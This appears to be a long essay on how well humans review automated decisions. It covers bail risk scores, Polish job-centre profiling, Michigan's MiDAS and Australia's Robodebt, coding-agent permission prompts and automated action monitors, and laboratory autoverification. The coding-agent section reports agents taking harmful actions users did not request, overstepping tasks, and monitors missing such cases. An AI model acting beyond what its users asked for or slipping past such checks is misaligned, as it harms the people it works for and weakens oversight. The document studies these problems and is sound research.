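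Albright (2025) describes the program's eligibility rules in a separate study, *No Money Bail, No Problems?*. The charges had to be on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance. The defendant needed a risk score below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12, and the arrest could not be for something like breaking the conditions of an earlier release. About 21% of cases qualified. The charge list excluded far more cases than the score did, since three-quarters of all cases had a low enough score but only about a third had eligible charges.

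Before the program, judges released 19.8% of these defendants on recognizance and required money up front from 32.9%. Nearly all the others got *unsecured bail*, which costs nothing at first but leaves the defendant owing a set sum if they miss court or are rearrested. The 2011 law recommended release without money up front, so judges were departing from the recommendation in roughly a third of the least serious cases they saw.

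Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same counties, before and after each county joined.

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before | Change due to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Required to pay money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Out of jail within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average time in jail before trial | 48.9 hours | −20.7 hours |
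| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| Arrested again before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 points (not statistically significant) |

In a year, the program spared defendants about 223,000 hours in jail but led to about 360 more missed court dates, which is 26 days in jail avoided for each additional missed date. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs jail time against missed court dates, but Albright estimates that the program saved the government money.

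The judges could tell who was more reliable. The people they chose to release on recognizance were about half as likely to miss court as those the program later added. Money bail also had some effect. Among people who no longer had to pay it, an additional 12% missed court and an additional 4.6% were rearrested. But almost half of this group got out within a day when they would otherwise have stayed longer, typically over a few hundred dollars. Unsecured bail seems to have achieved almost nothing. Compared with automatic release, it delayed people's release without making them noticeably more likely to appear in court or avoid rearrest.

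This removal was formal, and it came after years in which the judges had often disagreed with the tool, not after they had drifted into approving whatever it suggested. The program's stated purpose was to save resources for higher-risk cases, but it also deliberately limited the judges' discretion, which is why it changed so much more than the 2011 law had. When Illinois abolished money bail in 2023, activists likewise argued for binding rules because judges had made too little use of their freedom to be lenient.

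Kentucky didn't wait for a highly reliable tool either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky used for the program. When a randomly chosen defendant who went on to misbehave is compared with one who didn't, such tools give the first a higher score about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The state could accept this useful but unimpressive accuracy because a mistake usually meant that someone accused of a minor offence missed a hearing.

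### Why Spanish officials rarely disagree

Officials who use risk scores elsewhere override them much less often. In Spain, a police officer who takes a report of violence by a partner or former partner fills in a questionnaire. A system called VioGén turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. They could raise it but not lower it. In Catalonia's prisons, staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend or become violent, which affects decisions about leave and parole. According to press reports, staff change around 3% of its results.

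| Setting | Who decides | Share of recommendations or scores overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky after the 2011 law | Judges | More than half of the recommendations to release without money |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Judges | 18% |
| Dane County, with the printout | Judge | About 25% |
| ICE, first year and after the 2014 changes | Officers and supervisors | 22%, then 7.6% |
| VioGén | Police | About 5%, upwards only |
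| RisCanvi | Prison staff | About 3% |

Workload does not explain the gap well. Bail judges often override risk scores even though they decide in minutes, sometimes over the phone. A short review makes careful judgement unlikely, but a hurried person with strong habits can disagree as quickly as agree.

A duty to justify disagreement may matter more, depending on what happens to the justification. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason, but two words were enough. An officer who must defend a written reason to a superior has much more to lose. Judges also have an independence that police and prison staff lack. In Kentucky, not even prosecutors reviewed the first bail decision, whereas a supervisor could reverse an ICE officer's decision to release someone. Independence isn't essential for disagreement, though, since ICE officers at first overrode the tool about as often as the mid-Atlantic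 judges did.

The Spanish figures may also have a more innocent explanation, because the police officer who can override VioGén also fills in the questionnaire. An officer who is worried about a woman may express this in the answers, and the score would then already contain the officer's judgement, leaving little to override. In Kentucky one person filled in the checklist and another made the decision, so any disagreement had to appear as an override. Spanish police also can't lower a risk level, so VioGén's override rate leaves out every case where the officer thinks the level is too high.

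A version of the Dane County trial could distinguish between these explanations. In a random selection of cases, the police could ask officers to record their own view of the risk before the software displays its level, and then use the software's level as usual, so that no woman would lose protection. If the officers' first views matched the software 95% of the time, the low override rate would mostly reflect agreement. If they matched only 70% of the time, as the judge's did in Dane County, it would mean that officers who disagreed with the software were mostly deferring to it.

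## Unemployment offices in Poland and Michigan

Clerks in Polish job centres overrode their software even less often than the Spanish police and prison staff did. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted every unemployed person in Poland into one of three groups, and in an early official count, clerks had changed about six results in 1,000. During part of that period, Michigan used a program to accuse people of unemployment fraud and fine them without a clerk deciding anything, and the accusations were nearly always wrong.

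### Three profiles and 24 questions

Before 2014, Polish law listed groups who had priority for training, subsidised jobs and similar help. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that about 90% of the unemployed belonged to such a group, but fewer than 13% received any of this help in 2011. Clerks therefore had to choose who got it. The labour ministry had little authority over local job centres, and it introduced the program partly to regain control over that choice.

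A clerk completed a 24-item questionnaire for each person. The program filled in eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records. The clerk asked the remaining questions aloud and ticked one or more of the listed answers for each. The ministry advised clerks not to show these lists to the person. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant that the person was harder to employ. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list some of the scores in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* Believing that the job centre should find you work added seven points, registering mainly to get health insurance added four, and being a woman added one.

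| Profile | Points | Meant for | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 22 | The most employable | Mainly job offers, with training or start-up money in justified cases |
| II | 23 to 59 | People who needed support | Almost everything, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| III | 60 to 155 | People furthest from work | Special programmes and outsourced services, which few offices had |

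About a third of the unemployed were in profile III. Most of them could get almost no help, but they kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, which suited some of them. The questionnaire leaked onto the internet, and Flaszyńska (2020) reports in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that some people gave answers they knew would put them in profile III so that the job centre would leave them alone.

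Unlike a credit score, the points were not based on past outcomes, because nobody had estimated people's chances of finding work. The ministry adjusted the formula until about 20% of people fell into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III. Later it quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool failed basic methodological standards and relied on unreliable data. The tool's own reliability is hard to determine because the ministry never defined what would make a profile correct.

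### Why clerks left the profiles alone

The program only recommended a profile, and the clerk made the final decision. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 ministry document showing that 49.3% of clerks had changed a profile at least once, but that clerks had changed only 0.58% of all the profiles assigned. The average clerk was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so this is one or two changes per clerk. These figures can cover only about the first year of the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a higher figure, "below 4 per cent", from a 2022 study, which may cover a different period or sample, but even that is low for such a crude tool.

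Clerks had practical reasons not to change the recommendation. Accepting it required no explanation, but a clerk who changed it had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change. Clerks also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

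Automation bias is a poor explanation, because many job centres had a low opinion of the tool. The ministry surveyed 327 of them in 2016. According to the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the official reasons for the bill that later abolished the profiles, 44.6% said profiling did not help them target assistance better, and 54.1% said the system was too rigid for them to work effectively. *How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish clerks supervised the program, also looks beyond the clerks' own thinking to policy, organization, professional standards and the technology itself. Flaszyńska notes that staff complained they could not help someone because of the person's profile, although they had assigned that profile themselves and could change it. They seem to have treated profiling as a form to complete.

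But the override rate understates the clerks' influence, because they also filled in the answers. Suppose someone's answers add up to 62 points, which means profile III. Seven of those points are for saying that the job centre should find them work. If the clerk instead ticks that the person has a chance but needs support, the total falls to 55 and the program recommends profile II. The clerk has changed the outcome, but the case is recorded as agreement with the program.

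Some Polish clerks described doing something like what we could only suspect of the Spanish police officers who fill in a risk questionnaire. The Polish questionnaire had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to work. One clerk told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address. Staff at the same office might also make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many clerks treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment and sometimes adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. Nobody has measured how often clerks made these adjustments.

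Clerks still had the formal power to change a profile, but their review had therefore become close to nominal. They still used some judgement in the interview, where it was harder to check. Unemployed people could not see which answers the clerk had ticked and had no separate right to appeal against their profile. One man the researchers interviewed did not know that profiles existed.

### Poland keeps the clerk

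The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, investigated the system with Sztandar-Sztanderska. According to Panoptykon (2016), their October 2015 report criticised the system's secrecy and argued that its criteria led to discrimination. The ministry had refused to disclose the scoring, saying people would cheat if they knew it. Panoptykon sued and won access in 2016, and it persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to take the profiles to the Constitutional Tribunal.

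On June 6, 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister set the rules for profiling by regulation, with effect 12 months later (*The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). The constitution requires rules on collecting this kind of personal data to be in an act of parliament. The judges rejected the complaint that people had no separate way to appeal a profile. Neither decision depended on whether clerks were really making the decisions about profiles.

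Parliament could have moved the rules into an act and kept the profiles, but the government chose to drop them, citing the ruling, the job centres' complaints and criticism from the national audit office. Since June 2019, clerks have been able to offer any unemployed person any kind of help the law provides.

Flaszyńska reports that the ministry kept the program's questionnaire as an optional aid and left the formula for its two underlying scales unchanged, though clerks no longer had to calculate a score. In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked all 340 job centres whether they could still identify the people furthest from work, and all 317 that replied said they could. One used its own letters, with A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III. The job centres were judging their own work, and low unemployment had given them more time per person, so this is only modest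 evidence that clerks did well without the program. It does suggest that after five years of profiling they still knew how to assess people, or at least thought they did.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system cost $47 million, according to a Guardian article reposted by Boing Boing (2016). MiDAS checked for discrepancies between what people had told the agency and other records, such as wages reported by their employers.

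In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a suit against officials and contractors involved with the system, a federal appeals court summarized the claimants' account of what happened next. MiDAS sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that people had no reason to check once their benefits had ended. If they did not reply within ten days, the program concluded that they had committed fraud. It could also reach that conclusion from the answers they ticked. It then issued the finding and set the penalty. Fraud requires intent, and failing to reply is very weak evidence of intent when the person may never have seen the questionnaire.

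The claimants also said that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the last three weeks. Spreading the earnings evenly gives $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so the person seems to have hidden $1,500 of income while claiming, even though the employer's total and the arithmetic are correct. A clerk could have cleared this up by asking the employer when the person last worked.

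The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, the highest in the country. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest, including the repayment. Government Technology reports that the state seized tax refunds and took money from people's wages to collect these debts.

### What the state found when it checked

Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency divided about 50,000 cases into more than 20,000 that the computer had decided alone and roughly 28,000 with "some level of staff involvement". Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives exact figures for an initial review of the computer-only decisions. The Associated Press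 (2017) reported that by May 2017 the agency had also reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement. WKAR (2017) reported the final results that August.

| Cases | Reviewed | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | About 14,000 | About 6,200 | 44% |
| All fraud penalties reviewed by August 2017, where the person had not appealed | More than 62,000 | About 44,000 | 70% |

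The last row covers more cases than the other two rows combined, so it cannot be used to fill in the second row. A reversal means only that the state could not support its finding of fraud. Some people whose cases were reversed may have received too much money by mistake.

Staff probably did help, but they cannot account for most of the difference between 93% and 44%. About 56% of the findings with staff involvement held up, or some 15,700 of the 28,000. If staff had started with accusations as bad as the computer's own, of which only 6.5% held up, they would have had to go through about 240,000 to find that many real frauds, and throw out more than 200,000. MiDAS produced 53,633 fraud findings in the whole period, and nobody has reported rejections on anything like that scale. The staff must mostly have been handling stronger cases, perhaps because the people accused had replied to the questionnaire.

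Even so, the agency reversed nearly half of the findings its own staff had been involved in. It did not say what "involvement" meant. If a clerk only typed in a date or released a letter, these cases are weak evidence of how well a careful reviewer would have done. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did resist wrong scores from a child-welfare program, but they could consult other information about the family.

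### Refunds and lawsuits

The agency began requiring employees to review fraud findings shortly before the state's auditor general published a harsh report on the system. Workers had sued in federal court that year, and the settlement, announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), barred the agency from resuming automatic findings. The review led to $20.8 million in refunds. In July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

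Refunds did not compensate people for other harm the accusations had caused, such as bankruptcy or the loss of a home. A separate class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for people whose money the state had seized without a fair process. It began in 2015, and the state fought it for seven years, arguing first that the claimants had sued too late and then that they could not claim damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million.

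Complaints continued after Michigan brought back human review. In 2021, when staff had to review every accusation of fraud, a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people still called every day with problems similar to the earlier ones. These calls don't show how common errors were, because a lawyer known for such cases will hear from the unhappy claimants.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme makes it less likely that Michigan's failure was a one-off caused by a badly built program. Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income people reported with their tax records. Staff investigated the more suspicious mismatches, if necessary by getting pay records from employers. From 2015 the agency largely stopped investigating and told people to explain the mismatches themselves, from 2016 mostly through an online system. If someone did not provide payslips, the system spread their income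 evenly over the period, as MiDAS did, and calculated a debt.

A Royal Commission report in July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not fit the law. According to Australia's Federal Court, the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

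Two governments on opposite sides of the world replaced an investigation with the same flawed calculation and made the accused person responsible for correcting it. These cases are not a representative sample of automated welfare systems, because a system that worked would not have led to a Royal Commission. But they show that a government can formally remove human checks from a very unreliable process and keep it running for years.

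### Money, and who could have noticed

Poland's program needed clerks to ask 16 of its questions and choose the answers, so there was a practical reason to keep them whether or not they caught errors. MiDAS could get its data from employers and its replies from an online form, so a clerk looked like an avoidable cost. According to widely published accounts, the Michigan agency laid off about 400 people, a third of its staff, around the time it introduced the system.

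Fraud findings also brought in money. MIRS News Service reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in the four years ending in 2015. MiDAS started about two years into that period, so it can't have caused all of the growth. Australia's 2015 budget projected savings of about A$1.7 billion over five years from tougher checks on welfare payments. These figures don't prove that officials knowingly accepted false accusations in return for revenue, but a debt collected from an innocent person looked the same in the accounts as one collected from a fraudster, which made the programs look successful.

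Most of the people who noticed Michigan's errors were the accused, and many noticed only when money disappeared from their pay. Those who appealed reached administrative law judges, whose decisions exposed some of the problems, but the agency could treat each decision as a single lost case. Similarly, in Australia, tribunal members ruled against income averaging in 2017. The government did not appeal, so the rulings applied only to the people who had brought the cases, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

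In Poland, a person wrongly denied a training course saw little sign of the mistake. The clerk was better placed to see it, but correcting it openly meant writing an explanation for the ministry. The system ended because campaigners obtained the formula and a court objected to where the rules were written down.

No published evidence suggests that Michigan checked a random sample of MiDAS's findings before relying on them, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender. A sample much smaller than several hundred cases would have been enough. Because 93% of the findings were wrong, an investigator who reopened ten at random would almost certainly have found at least six wrong ones. Such an audit would have been harder in Poland, because somebody would first have had to decide what a correct profile was.

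## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

Before the AI company Anthropic stopped requiring people to approve the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, it tested the people as well as the software. Michigan's unemployment agency apparently skipped this kind of test. Anthropic has also published how often users approved the agent's requests and how many had switched the requests off. No insurer, army or court has released such a complete record of how a review was used day to day and then formally removed.

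### What the programmer approves

A coding agent takes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault on a website, and works through it in many steps. It reads and changes files, runs commands on the programmer's computer and responds to the results. Claude Code's original default settings, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, required the programmer's permission for every file change and command. A *permission prompt* showed the proposed action, and the programmer allowed or refused it.

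Approval prompts guard against harm that reading the finished code would not reveal. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. Programmers can also review the agent's plan before it starts work and its code after it finishes.

### High approval rates and ways around the prompts

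In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The increase may mean that users became less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, and the two figures may cover different mixes of users.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. It contrasts the 3% of prompts that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject. This suggests that the same people still exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. But we shouldn't expect the two rates to be close, because a plan contains many choices a programmer might disagree with, and rejecting a plan is probably often a way to ask for changes.

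Users' settings are clearer evidence that many of them did not want this review:

- In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.
- 62% had either turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. Some of them may only have done this for something harmless.
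- 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

Claude Code's users could waive their own review, and many did before Anthropic changed the default, whereas a medical director at Cigna could not abolish the rule that required a doctor's signature.

Independent surveys also found a lot of inattentive approval. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 people who work in software about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Neither survey used a representative sample, and respondents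 may have overstated how careful they were.

#### Supervising by interruption

Experienced users seem to have replaced some of this review with watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

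Interruptions show that somebody is watching, but people mostly interrupt to keep the work on track. In Anthropic's data, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A person is also unlikely to interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

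The agents were becoming more reliable during this period, which would justify some loosening of review. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But reliability doesn't seem to explain all of the loosening. Among all users, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, and they grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a better model came out. Anthropic suggests that users were gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks.

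Developers also care about what happens when an agent fails. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or ways to undo the damage.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. If they approved the command, nothing dangerous ran.

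Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check that Anthropic built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
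| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, although people often justify keeping a human reviewer by saying that a person will catch what the machine misses. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the software were, if anything, harder for people to catch too.

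The testers' performance declined during a session, as attention tends to when warnings are rarely real. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is little better than chance, since Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts, and someone who refused 3% at random would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, and more frequent breaks would not have fixed the rest, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

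#### How far the result applies

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving the command. A programmer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while natural mistakes are often less obvious.

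Anthropic also designed this test of its own product, and it benefits when customers can leave its agent running for hours, so an independent repeat would be valuable. It didn't report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's data from March, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by the agent in employees' sessions, so the check probably didn't score well just by blocking indiscriminately.

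People do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide whether to approve each action spent an average of about eight seconds on each one. They blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions but only about 6% of the actions the task required, so they were clearly telling the two kinds apart.

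Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overstepped the task. They also had to judge whether the user had asked for something, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. The two percentages therefore measure different skills, but Yan's result is a good reason not to treat 13.6% as a general limit on human review.

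Asking less often may not be enough to restore attention. Yan had another group write rules in advance for certain kinds of action, such as spending money. Each rule allowed the action, forbade it or required a prompt. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan did not assign all participants at random, and the rules affected which actions people saw, so the rules may not have caused the difference.

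Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm. It also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in sessions that used the automated check, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the check prevented no harm.

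### From an option to the default

Anthropic calls the replacement *auto mode*. A second AI model reviews actions that might do harm and allows or blocks them. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as an optional preview for customers on its Team plan. On August 7 it announced that auto mode would be the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. Large companies and some other customers still had to opt in. On October 22 Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November auto mode was the default on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani 2026).

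This was a mild form of formal removal. Users who change nothing no longer have to approve each action, but they can return to manual approval at any time, and the software asks for their decision when the check keeps blocking the agent.

Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is the right comparison for someone who does click through prompts, but as human review gets worse, the standard a machine must meet to replace it drops. A check that stopped only 20% of dangerous commands would have stopped more of them than Anthropic's testers did.

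In March, Anthropic had said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. Auto mode's check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where the problem was discovered later, so attentive people had caught at least some of them. Careful reviewers who don't notice the new default therefore have the most to lose from it.

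Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. Among its business customers, those who used auto mode produced about 25% more *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. These gains would have made the change attractive even if people had reviewed prompts well, so we can't conclude that Anthropic removed the review only because it had failed.

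### Similar changes at OpenAI and Amazon

OpenAI introduced a similar option for its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the same user habits that Anthropic found. Some users gave the agent full access, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python". In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would previously have required a person's approval. The automated reviewer approves 713 of these and rejects seven. After the rejections, the agent finds another way to proceed in four cases and asks the user in the other three.

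OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do, but it also stopped the agent in about 90% of test cases where the agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues did not test people on the same cases, so OpenAI has weaker evidence than Anthropic that its software does better than a human reviewer.

Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine has argued against relying on repeated human approvals. People who have to approve an agent's actions again and again start well, Brandwine said, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Brandwine gave no measurements. Amazon instead holds whoever deployed an agent responsible for what it does, whether or not they approved each step, and its logs record that the agent acted on that person's behalf. This does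 not require anyone to claim they checked everything, but holding someone responsible after an outage does not prevent it.

One OpenAI team has also formally made human review of finished code optional. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code, tests and documentation. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests over five months into a codebase of around a million lines. Other agents do almost all of the reviewing.

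Volume was a large part of the reason the team made review optional. Each engineer produced about 3.5 pull requests a day, averaging roughly 670 lines each, for a total of more than 2,300 lines. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take over six hours. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work, but admits that this approach would be irresponsible in a slower project. The account gives no error rate from before or after the change. The product was an internal trial with hundreds of users, where a mistake does less harm than it would in a hospital's software.

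### The reviews that people still do

For most programmers, some human review remains before the agent starts, after it finishes, and during especially risky work. There is much less evidence about how well these reviews work than about how well permission prompts work.

Plans get the most visible scrutiny. Users reject 39% of them, which means they are reading at least some and changing what the agent does. But users may mostly be expressing preferences about what to build, and nobody has published a test of whether they catch errors deliberately planted in plans. Approving a good plan also doesn't protect against a bad command that the agent decides on later.

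Review of finished code matters more, because companies using auto mode tend to rely on it. Some, such as the self-driving company Nuro, let agents work overnight and have engineers look at the resulting pull requests in the morning. About half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. But 69% of all respondents agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the agents' output, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

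Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that some took the shortcut of treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests catch many faults, but only the kinds that someone thought to test for. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), the most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 users mentioned. The controlled study described earlier suggests that this worry is justified, since its 36 participants missed defects that triggered no warning.

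Salerno and colleagues cite research finding that teams in shared projects merged AI-assisted pull requests faster than purely human ones, and left fewer comments and reviews on them. That could mean weaker review, or that people used AI for simpler changes. At OpenAI, a model also reviews every pull request automatically. If people come to assume that the model has found the bugs, much as Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, they could review less carefully themselves.

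Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, and some customers do. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each step by hand when a session touches such systems. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

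Reviewing only a few risky moments is more realistic than reviewing everything, and people do check some actions more carefully than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But high stakes don't reliably make people careful. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure someone or cause other serious harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

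A programmer who turns approval prompts back on for a risky task, as Kunsman does, sees fewer of them and knows why they matter. That should help the programmer catch a dangerous command, but nobody has published a test that planted one in such a session.

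## Medical tests: reviewers removed after measurement

Hospital laboratories began letting software release routine blood results without a person's approval about two decades before Anthropic changed the default for its coding agent. Some breast-screening programmes are now moving from two radiologists per scan to one. Unlike Michigan's unemployment agency, the hospitals that have published their methods tested the replacement before relying on it. These hospitals are probably more careful than average, since a laboratory that skipped the testing would have little to publish.

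### How a laboratory releases a blood result

A blood result can be wrong even when the machine works perfectly. Red cells may have burst and leaked potassium into the sample, or a nurse may have put one patient's blood in a tube labelled with another patient's name. Laboratory staff therefore looked at each result before the doctor saw it. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Turkish hospital where a technician checked the results first and a clinical biochemist checked them again.

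In *autoverification*, software applies written rules instead and releases any result that passes them all. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry and immunoassay*, lists the rules at another Turkish hospital, which introduced them in 2023:

- The result has to fall within a set range, often the normal range plus an allowance for measurement error. Dangerously high or low values always go to a person.
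- It must not differ too much from the patient's last result, if there is one from the past 90 days.
- The instrument must not have raised a flag, for instance for a clot or a damaged sample.
- Related results have to make sense together. Very high potassium with low calcium suggests that an additive from the wrong kind of tube got into the blood.

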